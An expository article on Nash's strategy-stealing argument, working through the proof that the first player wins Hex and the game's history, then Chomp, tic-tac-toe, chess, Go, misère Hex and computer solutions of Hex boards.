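# Nash's strategy-stealing argument in Hex, Chomp and AI alignment

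## Hex and the proof that the first player wins

The strategy-stealing argument is a proof that the second player in certain two-player games cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If the second player had one, the first player could copy it and win too, but they cannot both win. The American mathematician John Nash used the argument around 1949 to show that the first player can always win Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Mathematicians have since applied it to many other games, including tic-tac-toe and the game of Chomp, in which players take turns eating pieces of a chocolate bar with one poisoned square. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the name and part of the idea for an assumption about competition between humans and AI systems.

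Nash's proof is non-constructive. It shows that a winning strategy exists without producing one, so a player who understands the proof still doesn't know where to put the first stone.

### The rules

A Hex board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells with n cells along each side. The usual size is 11×11. One player, Red, owns the top and bottom edges, the other, Blue, owns the left and right edges, and each corner cell belongs to both edges it touches. Red goes first, and the players take turns placing one stone of their own colour on any empty cell. They never move or remove stones. Red wins by completing a chain of touching red stones from top to bottom, and Blue wins by completing a blue chain from left to right.

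In this proof, a strategy is a complete rule that specifies a player's move in every position that can arise. A winning strategy is one that wins whatever the opponent does. A strategy for Blue, for example, must include a reply to each of Red's n² possible openings and to every move Red might make after that, until the game ends.

In Hex, the first player has a winning strategy on every n×n board. Lagarias and Sleator prove this theorem in a single paragraph in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, and their proof can be broken into four steps.

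### Step one: a full board has exactly one winner

If the players keep going until every cell holds a stone, exactly one of them will have a winning chain.

"At most one" is the easier half to believe. A red chain from top to bottom separates the left side of the board from the right, and a blue chain would have to pass through it. (It also means that playing on after somebody has won cannot change the result, so it does no harm to imagine every game running until the board is full.)

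To prove that at least one player wins, Gale, in *The Game of Hex and the Brouwer Fixed-Point Theorem*, follows a walk along the border between the colours. The argument adds red strips beyond the top and bottom edges of the board and blue strips beyond the left and right edges. At each corner, a short line separates the two strips that meet there. The walk starts outside the top-left corner, on the line between the red strip above and the blue strip to the left. It goes inward with red on the walker's left and blue on the right, always following lines that have red on one side and blue on the other.

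Each line ends at a junction where three cells meet (counting the outer strips as cells). Two of them are the red cell and the blue cell you have just walked between. The third matches one of these in colour and differs from the other, so there is exactly one way to continue, along the line between the third cell and the one of the opposite colour. The walk can never return to a junction it has already passed, because at most two of the lines meeting there separate red from blue, and the first visit used both.

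The board is finite, so the walk has to stop, and it can stop only at the lines at the other three corners. Red is still on your left, which rules out the bottom-right corner, where Red would be on your right. If you leave at the bottom-left, the red cells along your left side connect top to bottom and Red has won. If you leave at the top-right, the blue cells along your right side connect left to right and Blue has won.

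A filled Hex board always has exactly one winner because only three cells meet at each junction. This can fail on a square grid, where four cells meet at a point. Suppose red fills one diagonal of a 2×2 board and blue fills the other. Neither player has a chain if connected squares must share a side, but both do if touching at a corner is enough.

Cut the Knot's *Hex Can't End in a Draw* collects several shorter proofs, most of which are vulnerable on this point. In one, Blue cuts cells out of a paper board while Red colours them in. At the end, somebody pulls the top and bottom edges apart. Either the paper holds, and Red has a path, or it separates along a blue path. A critic of a very similar proof, which used water, sugar and granite, objected that the same reasoning would appear to cover square boards, where the conclusion is false. A defender replied that the proof does rely on the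 cells being hexagons, though this is left unstated. Anatole Beck, whose own 1969 proof took several pages, recalled a professor for whom "obvious" meant "difficult or impossible to prove". The theorem is deeper than the paper board suggests, since Gale showed that it is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a central result of topology. In two dimensions, Brouwer's theorem means that any continuous map of a disc into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

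### Step two: somebody has a winning strategy

Every game of Hex has a winner, but this alone does not prove that one of the players could have forced the win. That can be proved by working backward from the end of the game.

We label each full board with the colour of its winner, then work backwards through the positions with one empty cell, two empty cells, and so on. If it is Red's turn and at least one move leads to a position labelled "Red", we label the position "Red". If every move leads to a "Blue" position, we label it "Blue". When it is Blue's turn, we do the same with the colours exchanged. Every position gets exactly one label, and after n² rounds the labelling reaches the empty board.

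The player whose colour labels the empty board has a winning strategy. Whatever the opponent does, that player can always move so that the label stays the same, until the board is full and the label is the result. This reasoning requires a finite game with no dice and no hidden information. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine, 2016) cites it as Zermelo's theorem, which in general allows a win for the first player, a win for the second, or a draw.

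This step of the proof depends on Hex having no draws. Because the only labels are "Red" and "Blue", showing that the empty board is not "Blue" shows that it is "Red". In a game with draws, ruling out "Blue" would not be enough, because best play by both sides could still end in a tie.

### Step three: an extra stone never hurts

If Red has won on a full board, turning one of the blue stones red leaves Red's winning chain intact. But the proof needs a similar fact about unfinished games, that if Red can win from some position, Red can also win from that position with one more red stone on it.

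Red manages this by pretending that the extra stone is absent. The real board is then always the imagined board plus one red stone. Every move Blue makes is legal on both boards, and Red answers with the strategy that wins on the imagined one. If the strategy's next move is on the cell that holds the extra stone, Red plays on any other empty cell and treats the new stone as the extra one from then on. If there is no other empty cell, the real board is full and already matches the imagined board after its last move, so Red has won. When the imagined game ends, Red has a chain on the imagined board, and every stone of that chain is also on the real board.

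Most presentations assume without careful proof that an extra stone can't hurt its owner. In *Set Colouring Games*, van Rijswijck (2006) criticizes this "handwaving" and gives a formal proof that covers a much wider class of games. The step needs a proof because a small change to the rules can make it fail. In Misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. The board is still symmetrical and draws are still impossible, but an extra stone can now hurt its owner, and Lagarias and Sleator prove that the second player wins on an n×n board whenever n is odd. On the 1×1 board, for example, the first player has to fill the only cell, which completes a chain and loses the game.

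### Step four: the steal

Suppose, for contradiction, that Blue has a winning strategy as the second player. Call it S.

Red first places a stone anywhere and then ignores it. Blue replies. Apart from the ignored stone, the board now has a single Blue stone on it, and it is Red's turn. Blue, as second player, faces the same position after Red's opening move, but with the colours and edges swapped.

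A reflection fixes this. Red imagines flipping the board over its long diagonal, so that the cell in row i and column j moves to row j and column i, the top edge moves to the left, and the bottom edge moves to the right. Red also imagines swapping the colour of every stone. Blue's lone stone is now a lone red stone, and Red looks up the reply to it in S, undoes the flip, and plays a red stone in the resulting cell. Red does the same on every later turn. If the resulting cell is ever the one under the ignored stone, Red plays elsewhere, as in step three.

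Red is now following a winning strategy with one extra stone on the board. By step three the extra stone does no harm, so Red wins against every defence, including S. But S also wins by assumption, so both players would win the same game, which step one ruled out. Therefore S does not exist, so Blue has no winning strategy, and by step two Red has one.

The proof uses symmetry in the flip, which requires a board with equal sides. On a board with one row and two columns, Red needs only one stone to connect top to bottom, while Blue needs both cells to connect left to right, so Red wins even when Blue starts. On larger boards with unequal sides, the player with the shorter distance to cross can also win whether moving first or second. In *twist and turn*, Hayward (2011) describes a joke machine that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built using this fact. The machine played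 on a 7×8 board disguised to look regular, and it always won.

Bonnet and colleagues say that strategy stealing requires a symmetrical game with no zugzwang, a term they take from chess for a position in which having to move is a disadvantage. The argument shows only that the second player cannot force a win. Because Hex cannot end in a draw, it follows that the first player can force one.

### The 2×2 board

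On the smallest interesting board it is possible to check everything by hand.

```
  A   B
    C   D
```

Every pair of cells touches except A and D, which are the acute corners of the rhombus. B and C lie on its short diagonal. Red needs two touching stones, one in the top row and one in the bottom row, so Red's winning pairs are A and C, B and C, and B and D. Blue needs two touching stones in different columns, so Blue's winning pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D.

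If Red opens at B, either C or D would complete a chain. Blue can take only one of them, and Red wins with the other. An opening at C wins in the same way, through A or B.

If Red opens at A, only C would complete a chain, so Blue takes it. Blue can then win at either B or D, and Red can block only one. An opening at D loses by the same reasoning, with Blue replying at B. So two of the four openings win and two lose.

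On this board, Red can place the arbitrary stone at A and then lose. This seems to conflict with step four, where Red could start "anywhere at all". It also shows that the first move in Hex matters, though many people come away from the proof thinking that Red can win from any opening by borrowing Blue's strategy.

The steal fails when Red tries to carry it out. Red opens at A and ignores the stone, and Blue plays C. Red flips the board, which turns the blue stone at C into a red stone at B, and looks up Blue's winning reply to an opening at B. No such reply exists because B is a winning opening for Red, so Blue has no winning strategy for Red to steal.

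The strategy-stealing argument proves only that Red has at least one winning opening. Within the argument, the claim that Red wins from an arbitrary opening follows from the assumption that Blue has a winning strategy, so refuting that assumption removes the support for the claim. According to Hayward, Anatole Beck proved in 1969 that opening in an acute corner loses on every n×n board from 2×2 up.

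Experienced players cancel the first player's advantage with the swap rule, which lets the second player choose which side to play after seeing the opening stone. On the 2×2 board, the second player would take over a stone at B or C and leave one at A or D to its owner. Every opening is either winning or losing, so the second player has a winning strategy under the swap rule. Nash's argument does not apply there because the two players no longer have the same options.

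### Who found it

Piet Hein, a Danish poet, engineer and mathematician, designed Hex in 1942 and called it Polygon. He presented it in a lecture at Copenhagen University that December, and the newspaper *Politiken* published his article about it on 26 December. Hayward and Toft (2019), in *a beautiful game from the war*, translate what Hein described as the game's only rule: the players take turns marking empty fields, and the winner is the first to connect their own two edges with a path, which "can twist and turn".

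Hein seems to have known both facts later attributed to Nash. The *Politiken* article lists among his aims that exactly one player can connect. In *Piet Hein and John Nash*, Toft lists six properties that Hein wanted in a game, the last of which is that it cannot end in a draw. Toft adds two claims from the lecture, that the first player can win and that this can be proved. Notes for a lecture Hein gave in 1943 make the same claim, but add that the player would have to foresee every line of play to its end.

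That is good evidence that Hein knew the theorem several years before Nash. It is weaker evidence that he had a proof, because the sentences that later historians quote contain the claim that a proof exists but not the proof itself. In Toft's reconstruction, Hein argued that a draw is impossible because nobody can block locally where only three cells meet, and so "clearly (?)" nobody can block globally (the question mark is Toft's).

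Polygon disappeared from Denmark in 1943, when Hein fled the German occupation. It reappeared at Princeton, where Nash was a graduate student and players called it "Nash" or "John". Van Rijswijck dates this to 1947, Lagarias and Sleator to 1948, and Toft (2019), in *HEX*, to 1949. According to van Rijswijck, Nash devised the game specifically as an example in which one can prove that a winning strategy exists without finding it.

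It is less certain that Nash invented the game independently. He acknowledged that the Danish game came first and described Hex as "rediscovered by the author at Princeton", in a passage that van Rijswijck quotes. But Toft's list of the people involved with Hex at Princeton includes Aage Bohr, a Danish physicist who had studied alongside Jens Lindhard, who composed Hein's Polygon puzzles. Hein wrote to the columnist Martin Gardner in 1957 that he doubted the rediscovery was independent. Gardner could not settle the question and publicly gave Nash the benefit of the doubt, but he told Hein privately that the most likely explanation was a hint from a Danish source that Nash had since forgotten. These letters, which came to light in Hayward and Toft's book-length history of the game, record only suspicions, and nobody has produced a witness who showed Nash the game. Such a witness would affect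 the credit for inventing Hex much more than the credit for finding the proof.

Nash's own written version is *Some Games and Machines for Playing Them*, a February 1952 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. It contains the existence proof for symmetrical boards and the remark that "connection and blocking the opponent are equivalent acts". The report was an in-house document, so the 1949 date for the proof itself comes from later accounts.

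The wider public learned of Hex in July 1957 through Gardner's *Mathematical Games* column in Scientific American, which named Hein as the inventor. Gardner credited Nash with observing that the first player has a winning strategy, and later writers usually cite the Hex chapter in Gardner's 1959 book for a condensed form of the proof. Toft dates the first published proof of the no-draw theorem to Anatole Beck's 1969 book, though others point to a 1961 book by the engineer John R. Pierce.

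József Beck, a mathematician who wrote a standard book on games of this type in 2008, credits the first publication of the strategy-stealing method to a 1963 paper by Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett on generalised tic-tac-toe, rather than to Nash or Gardner. Gardner's book had come out four years earlier, so the credit is hard to defend for Hex. It makes more sense for the general method, which Hales and Jewett extended beyond Hex to games that can end in a draw.

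## Chomp and other games: where the argument works and where it fails

Nash's strategy-stealing argument in Hex relies on reflecting the board and on the fact that an extra stone does no harm. The proof for the first player in Chomp requires neither and takes only a few sentences.

### Chomp

Chomp players share a rectangular chocolate bar. Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, and the square at row 1, column 1 is poisoned. On each turn a player picks a remaining square and eats it, along with every remaining square whose row and column numbers are both at least as large. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

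Frederik Schuh published the game in 1952 without any chocolate, according to *The game of Chomp*, a web page by the mathematician Andries Brouwer (not the Brouwer of the fixed-point theorem). In Schuh's version, the players take turns naming divisors of a fixed number. Nobody may name a multiple of a number that has already come up, and whoever has to name 1 loses. The divisors of 36 fit on a 3×3 bar:

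```
 1   2   4
 3   6  12
 9  18  36
```

Naming 6 rules out 6, 12, 18 and 36, and a bite at row 2, column 2 removes the four squares that match those numbers. David Gale, who also linked Hex to the fixed-point theorem, later reinvented the game using a chocolate bar, and Martin Gardner named it Chomp.

The first player has a winning strategy on every board larger than one square. Suppose the first player opens by biting off only the far corner, the square in the last row and last column. If this opening wins, the claim is proved. If it doesn't, the opponent has a winning reply at some other square, because Chomp is finite and has no draws. Any opening bite removes the far corner, so opening at that other square leaves the same bar as the corner bite followed by the reply. The first player can therefore open there instead and leave the opponent in a lost position, meaning one in which the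 player to move loses against best play.

In Hex, the first player takes over a whole strategy and follows it to the end of the game with an extra stone on the board, but in Chomp, the first player takes over only a single reply. The first player doesn't need to reflect that reply, because both players eat from the same bar under the same rules. There is also no extra move to account for, because the larger bite includes the corner bite.

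An extra move in Chomp can be fatal. A player facing only the poisoned square would rather pass. Every lost position in Chomp is a zugzwang, since a player who could pass would hand the same lost position to the opponent. Bonnet and colleagues' condition for strategy stealing, a symmetrical game without zugzwang, therefore covers the Hex kind of steal but not the Chomp kind. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) treats the two kinds separately. The Chomp kind requires an opening move whose effect is included in the effect of every other move.

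An infinite bar has no far corner, so the first player can't open by taking it. If the bar is two-dimensional and infinite in both directions, the first player can still win with the strategy for square boards described below. If it is three-dimensional and infinite in all three directions, every game still ends after finitely many moves, but Brouwer's page lists the winner as unknown. Gale offered $200 for the answer.

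### The 3×3 bar

Suppose the first player bites off the far corner, and the opponent replies at row 2, column 2. The bar goes through these two positions, with P for the poisoned square:

```
P o o      P o o
o o o      o
o o        o
```

The player who has to move from the L on the right loses. Whenever that player shortens one arm, the opponent shortens the other to match. Eventually both arms are gone and that player has to take the poisoned square, so the corner bite loses.

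The first player can steal this reply by opening at row 2, column 2. That bite removes four squares at once and leaves the same L with the opponent to move, so the first player wins.

No other opening wins on this board. The opponent beats a bite at row 2, column 3 or at row 3, column 2 by biting at row 2, column 2. A bite in the first row or first column either eats the poison or leaves a smaller rectangle, where the opponent moves next and wins by the theorem.

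### Which bars have a known strategy

On a bar with one row, the first player eats everything except the poisoned square. On an n×n bar with n at least 2, the first player bites at row 2, column 2, which leaves an L with equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. On a non-square bar with at least two rows and two columns, the same bite leaves arms of different lengths, and the opponent wins by trimming the longer one to match the shorter.

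On a bar with two rows, the corner bite wins. It leaves the top row one square longer than the bottom row, and the first player can restore that difference after every reply. If the opponent shortens the bottom row, the first player cuts the top row to one more than its new length. If the opponent bites into the top row, the rows become equal, and the first player takes the last square of the bottom row. *On Three-Rowed Chomp* (Brouwer, Horváth and colleagues, 2005) reports Gale's conjecture that the corner bite always loses on bars with at least three rows and three columns.

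With three rows there is no simple recipe. The winning opening is at row 2, column 3 on a 3×4 bar, and at row 3, column 4 on a 3×5 bar. Gale had found exactly one winning opening on every three-row bar with up to 100 columns, and Brouwer and colleagues extended the check to 100,000. Sheiner (2026) proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that there is exactly one for every length, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The move is always in the second or third row. For bars with up to 12 columns, it is in the third row when there are 2, 5, 7, 9 or 12 columns, and in the second otherwise.

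In *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp*, Garg (2026) computed all 961,619,972 lost positions in four-row Chomp with rows of up to 3,000 squares, but found no formula for them.

Ken Thompson and M. Beeler discovered that larger bars can have several winning openings. The 8×10 bar, for example, has two. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2018), in *All the Winning Bites for a by b Chomp*, listed the winning openings for every bar up to 14×14 and pledged a $100 donation for a bar with at least three. The 10×42 bar has exactly three, at row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, found this bar with code and proofs written by Anthropic's language model Claude. The same search found eighteen bars with exactly two winning openings, counting a bar and its transpose as one.

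The observation behind the strategy-stealing argument explains why these three openings go down and to the left like a staircase. No winning bite can contain another. If one did, the opponent could answer the smaller bite with the larger one and leave the first player in a lost position, so the smaller bite would not be winning. Padhi uses this to prove that a square bar always has an odd number of winning openings. Flipping the bar over its diagonal pairs up the winning openings off the diagonal. Only one winning opening is on the diagonal, at row 2, column 2, because one of any two diagonal bites always contains the other.

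### Tic-tac-toe and other Maker-Maker games

The form of strategy-stealing used in Hex applies to every Maker-Maker game. In these games, two players take turns claiming elements of a set, and the first to own a whole winning set wins. In tic-tac-toe, the elements are the nine cells and the winning sets are the eight lines. Both players want the same lines, so the first player can copy a strategy for the second player without flipping the board, and an extra mark never hurts its owner.

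The second player therefore has no winning strategy in any such game. Krivelevich (2014), in *Positional Games*, calls this "perhaps the single most powerful result in positional games" and then "rather useless", because it gives the first player no strategy to follow.

The strategy-stealing argument also leaves open whether the first player can win. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with best play, and the only practical way to prove this is to go through the cases. To prove a first-player win by strategy stealing, we also need a theorem that rules out draws, as the Hex theorem does for Hex.

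Some higher-dimensional versions of tic-tac-toe provably cannot end in a draw. The board has n cells along each side in d dimensions, and a player wins by completing any straight line of n cells, including diagonals. The Hales and Jewett (1963) theorem implies that for every n, once d is large enough, any way of filling the board with two kinds of mark produces a complete line of one kind. The first player therefore has a winning strategy, by the strategy-stealing argument. The proof doesn't show what that strategy is, and the dimension it requires may be extremely large.

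*Hypercube Tic-Tac-Toe* (Golomb and Hales, 2002) describes play on two small boards. The 3×3×3 board cannot be filled without a line, and the first player wins easily by starting in the centre. The 4×4×4 board can be filled without a line, so the strategy-stealing argument guarantees the first player only a draw, but a computer search showed that the first player wins there too. According to Oren Patashnik, who helped solve the 4×4×4 game, the full strategy would be as thick as a phone book.

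When the sides are long compared with the number of dimensions, the second player can draw, often by a method simple enough to write on the board. Here is one for 5×5:

```
u a h a v
f b b i j
c g . i c
f g d d j
v e h e u
```

Each of the twelve lines has its own pair of cells, marked with the same letter. The top row has the two a's, and the left column has the two f's. Whenever the first player takes one cell of a pair, the second player takes the other (or plays anywhere, if the first player took the centre or the partner is already occupied), so the first player never completes a line. Hales and Jewett proved more generally, as Erdős and Selfridge summarise, that the second player can force a draw if n is odd and at least 3^d − 1, or even and at least 2^(d+1) − 2.

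In a Maker-Maker game, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it, but an extra winning set can hurt the first player. Krivelevich points to games that the first player wins but that become draws when one more winning set is added. Both players can complete the new set, so the first player may have to use moves to defend against it.

Infinite boards cause a different problem. In a Ramsey game, the players claim lines between points, and the first to complete a chosen figure wins. If the figure is a set of q points with every pair joined, Ramsey's theorem rules out a draw on any large enough finite board, so the first player wins. *Strong Ramsey Games* (2016) considers the same game on infinitely many points. Strategy stealing still shows that the second player cannot force a win, but the game may go on forever, which counts as a draw. *Strong Ramsey Games in Unbounded Time* (2017) reports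 that the second player has an explicit drawing strategy in a related infinite game, where players claim groups of five points instead of pairs.

### Chess and Go

If Black had a winning strategy in chess, White might try to steal it by making a harmless first move and then playing as if Black. But there may be no harmless move, because chess doesn't allow passing, and in a zugzwang every legal move makes things worse. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on e7, and there are no other pieces. White wins if it is Black's turn, but the game is a draw if it is White's turn. An extra move can therefore hurt the player who makes it, so the strategy-stealing argument cannot rule out a forced win for Black from the starting position, though few players expect one.

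The argument would work in chess if players were allowed to pass, as Claude Shannon noted in 1950. If Black had a winning strategy, White could pass on the first turn and use the same strategy with the colours reversed. So White would have at least a draw.

Go does allow passing, so on an empty board with no points awarded in advance, the first player can steal the second player's strategy by passing. If the opponent passes too, the game is a tie, so the second player still doesn't win. But since the 1930s the second player has typically received komi, extra points that compensate for moving second. A first player who passes doesn't get the komi, and a strategy that wins by less than the komi would lose without it. On a 1×1 board, where neither player can place a stone, the second player wins by the komi.

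### Misère Hex

Nash's proof fails in misère Hex, where the player who completes a chain loses, because an extra stone can hurt its owner. The first player wins if the board's side length is even, and the second player wins if it is odd. Gardner credited this result to Robert Winder in a 1957 column, but Winder never published his proof. Lagarias and Sleator proved it with a more careful strategy-stealing argument.

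Suppose that Ann has a winning strategy, Bob doesn't, and Ann's strategy always ends the game with at least one cell empty. If Bob moves first, he places a stone anywhere, imagines that its cell is empty, and follows a reflected version of Ann's strategy. When the strategy calls for the occupied cell, he plays elsewhere, which he can always do because a spare cell is guaranteed. The strategy wins the imagined game for Bob, which means that Ann completes a chain in it and loses. Her chain is also on the real board, because the only difference there is an extra stone of Bob's on a cell that was empty in the imagined game. So Bob wins the real game, which contradicts the assumption that he has no winning strategy. If Bob moves second, he starts by imagining that Ann's first stone is absent, and a similar argument works because an extra stone of Ann's cannot break her chain either.

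So Ann's strategy must allow at least one game in which the board fills up. The last stone of that game completes a chain, and since Ann wins, Bob must have placed it. On a board with an even number of cells, the second player places the last stone, so Ann is first and Bob is second. On an odd board, Bob is first and Ann is second.

The 2×2 board from the previous section shows how misère Hex differs from ordinary Hex. Red opens at A, an acute corner, and after Blue's reply takes any free cell except C. Red's two stones then form no chain. Blue has to fill the last cell, and since a full board always has exactly one winning chain, the chain is Blue's and Blue loses. Opening at A loses in ordinary Hex, and the same reversal happens on every larger even board. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (Young and Hayward, 2017) recounts Ronald Evans's proof that an acute-corner opening wins misère Hex on those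 boards. Young and Hayward's program also confirmed that every opening loses in misère Hex on the 5×5 board.

In other misère games, the winner varies. In Sim, two players take turns drawing lines between six points, each in their own colour, and the first to complete a triangle in their colour loses. A draw is impossible, and a computer search showed that the second player can force a win. In misère tic-tac-toe on the 3×3×3 board, the first player wins by taking the centre and then always playing directly across the centre from the opponent's last move. The first player then never completes a line through the centre, and any other line they complete is the mirror image of one the opponent completed earlier.

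### The swap rule

The swap rule gives the second player the theoretical win in Hex, because that player can take over a winning opening and leave a losing one alone. In a game with draws, the option to swap guarantees the second player at least a draw.

Bodwin and Grossman describe a similar rule, which lets the first player in any game without draws begin by choosing which side to play. One side must have a winning strategy, so the first player can always win, but choosing correctly requires working out who wins the original game. Under the swap rule, the second player faces this problem, after an opening that the first player has picked to make it difficult. An acute-corner opening in ordinary Hex is easy to judge, because Anatole Beck proved that it loses, so the second player should not swap. An experienced first player instead opens on a cell that looks neither clearly winning nor clearly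 losing.

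## Finding the winning moves that the proof promises

Nash's proof establishes which player can win Hex on every n×n board, but it doesn't show that player where to move. *Solving 7×7 Hex* (Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) calls a position solved if we know which player wins it, and explicitly solved if we also know a winning strategy. Nash's proof solves the empty board at every size, but explicit solutions are known only for small boards.

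In principle, the backward labelling in step two of the proof finds a winning strategy on any board. But an 11×11 board has roughly 10^52 positions, so a practical method has to skip nearly all of them.

### Connections that the opponent cannot break

On a 3×3 board, Red can win by opening in the centre:

```
.   a   a
  .   R   .
    b   b   .
```

Red's stone touches two cells on the top edge, marked a, and two on the bottom edge, marked b. If Blue takes one a, Red takes the other, and likewise with the b's. No cell belongs to both pairs, so Blue cannot break both links with one stone. Hex players call each link a bridge. It is the simplest virtual connection, meaning a link that a player can complete even if the opponent moves first.

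Programs that solve larger boards build long virtual connections out of short ones. If one virtual connection joins the top edge to a red stone, another joins that stone to the bottom edge, and they share no empty cells, then Red can force a win. Red can also combine several weaker links that each need one more red stone to become a virtual connection. If no single cell belongs to all of these links, Blue cannot block them all in one move, so together they form a virtual connection.

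The program can also use threats to rule out moves. Suppose Blue threatens to win in several ways, each needing one more stone. Red must play on a cell that all the threats share, since any other move leaves one of them intact. In one 7×7 example from Hayward and colleagues, White opens at b6 (column b, row 6), and two threats cut Black's 48 possible replies to 13. The program examined only 197 positions to prove that White wins.

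Solvers also fill in cells whose outcome is already clear. If Red has a stone in the second row and the two top-row cells it touches are empty, the program can colour both red without changing who wins. For the opening at b7, this rule and a related one for skipping weak moves cut the search from 824,796 positions to 1,196.

### How far the solvers have got

According to *Solving Hex* (Arneson, Hayward and Henderson, 2010), Piet Hein worked out the 4×4 and 5×5 boards by hand in 1942. In the early 2000s, Jing Yang found winning openings by hand on boards up to 9×9. Hayward and colleagues were the first to solve any 7×7 position by computer, and determined the winner after each of the 49 openings in about 615 hours of computing. Henderson, Arneson and Hayward did the same for every 8×8 opening in *Solving 8x8 Hex* (2009). By 2010, Arneson and colleagues had solved 53 of the 81 openings on the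 9×9 board.

Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013), in *solving 10x10 hex*, finished the 9×9 board and solved a central opening on the 10×10 board, which wins. Their program ran up to 24 threads at once and concentrated on positions that looked cheapest to settle. The slowest 9×9 opening took nearly 111 days, and the 10×10 opening took nearly 64. Their figures for central openings show how quickly the work grows:

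| Board | Positions (approximate) | Solver calls for a central opening |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7×7 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 68 |
| 8×8 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 19,554 |
| 9×9 | 2.7 × 10^34 | 912,352 |
| 10×10 | 1.2 × 10^43 | 5,821,097,789 |
| 11×11 | 2.2 × 10^52 | unknown |

Liang, Wei and Wu later investigated running the solver on many computers, since a single machine has a limited number of cores. By 2020, researchers knew all the winning openings on boards up to 9×9 and, as Fabiano and Hayward (2020) report in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, four on the 10×10 board.

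More recent papers don't report a solution for 11×11, the usual size. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (Demer and Selinger, 2025) studies an 11×11 position in which Black starts with two stones, and even that was too large to give directly to a solver. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) says explicit strategies are known only for relatively small boards.

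Casco and colleagues ask how short a winning chain the first player can guarantee. The answer is three stones on the 3×3 board, five on the 4×4 board and seven on the 5×5 board. They prove the 5×5 result without a computer search. On an infinitely long strip five cells wide, a player crossing the short way can guarantee a chain of five.

Small boards also suggest patterns that nobody has proved in general. On every board up to 7×7, for example, each cell on the short diagonal is a winning opening. But no one has proved that any particular cell, such as the centre, wins on every board. Openings that always lose have been easier to find. The acute corners are one example, and Anatole Beck proved that on boards larger than 2×2 the first player also loses by opening next to an acute corner along their own edge.

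### Shannon's pairing strategy

If the sides of the board are unequal, there is a winning strategy simple enough to play without a computer. Suppose the board has n−1 rows and n columns, so that Red, who connects top to bottom, has the shorter distance to cross. Claude Shannon found a way to pair the cells so that Red wins even when Blue moves first. Here it is for three rows and four columns:

```
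a   b   c   c
  d   e   e   b
    f   f   d   a
```

Whenever Blue takes a cell, Red takes the other cell with the same letter. At the end, each pair has one red stone and one blue stone.

To see why Red wins, we can divide the board between the two c's, the two e's and the two f's into two mirror-image triangles, with the left edge of the board matching the bottom edge. If Blue has a chain from left to right, it starts at the left edge and at some point first leaves the upper-left triangle. The partners of the blue cells up to that point are red, and they form a mirror-image chain down to the bottom edge.

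The blue stretch and its red reflection touch at the dividing line, so they wall off the bottom-left corner. Blue's next cell is inside that corner, because the cell to the right is a red partner. To reach the right edge, Blue would have to pass through the red stones or go back through the same blue stretch. We can rule out going back by removing any loops from the chain before we start. So Blue has no such chain, and Red wins because a full board always has a winner.

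The strategy requires no search at any size. But on a square board it leaves Red one row short.

### Two stones on the 11×11 board

Henderson and Hayward (2015), in *A handicap strategy for Hex*, use a few extra stones to compensate for the missing row. They show that the first player needs to place at most ⌈(n+1)/6⌉ stones (rounding up) on the opening turn to reach a position with a known, efficient winning strategy.

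All of these stones go in the second row. Each touches two cells of the top row, and if Blue takes one of these, Red takes the other. The stones are close enough together that Red can also answer any blue stone in the gaps. Henderson and Hayward prove that colouring the whole top row red would not change the winner. The remaining n−1 rows and n columns form a board on which Shannon's strategy wins for Red, even with Blue to move. The extra stones already on that board can only help Red.

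On an 11×11 board, Red places two stones in the second row, in columns 4 and 10. Red then makes the matching local reply when Blue plays near the top, and takes the paired cell when Blue plays elsewhere. Before this result, the best general bound was about half the side length, or six stones on 11×11. The mathematician and Hex enthusiast Claude Berge used to give beginners three stones on that board, which suggests he didn't expect them to find a guaranteed win.

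For boards from 2×2 to 5×5, the formula gives a single stone, so the handicap strategy is an ordinary winning strategy. On the 2×2 board, the stone goes on C, one of the two winning openings found earlier. For boards 6×6 and larger, the formula gives at least two stones, though Nash's proof shows that one is enough if it is in the right place.

Demer and Selinger found another pair of winning stones on the 11×11 board. They divided the board into two regions, replaced each in turn with a small position that was no better for Black, and used a solver to check the results.

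### Deciding who wins a given position

Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in time that grows only polynomially. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan had already proved a similar result for a generalisation of Hex to arbitrary networks, as *Playing Games with Algorithms* recounts.

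Short wins are easier to find. Bonnet and colleagues proved that the exponential part of the time needed to search for a forced win in Hex depends on the number of moves allowed, not on the size of the board.

Demer and Selinger compare Hex with Bridg-It, a game by David Gale in which players draw lines between dots to connect opposite sides of a board. Like Hex, Bridg-It has no draws, but an efficient algorithm can determine the winner of any Bridg-It position. Every Bridg-It position can be rebuilt as a Hex position, but the reverse isn't true.

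Reisch's theorem doesn't show that it is hard to find a winning opening. The positions in his proof are generally asymmetric, so strategy stealing doesn't apply to them. As Bodwin and Grossman point out, a skilled player starting from an empty board might be able to win without reaching a hard position.

### When a winning move must exist

Bodwin and Grossman prove that finding a winning first move that strategy stealing guarantees is PSPACE-hard for symmetric Maker-Maker games, a class that includes Hex. The problem remains PSPACE-hard even when draws are impossible and both players have the same winning sets.

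Their proof turns any Hex position Q, with Red to move, into a new game. The players take turns claiming cells from two separate copies of Q and two special elements, r and b. Either player wins by being the first to own one of these:

- r and the cells that complete a win for Red in at least one copy
- b and the cells that complete wins for Blue in both copies
- both r and b

The game cannot end in a draw. If neither player owns both special elements, one has r and the other has b. Each full copy has a winning chain for either Red or Blue. The owner of r wins if at least one copy has a winning chain for Red, and otherwise the owner of b wins. By strategy stealing, the first player therefore has a winning opening.

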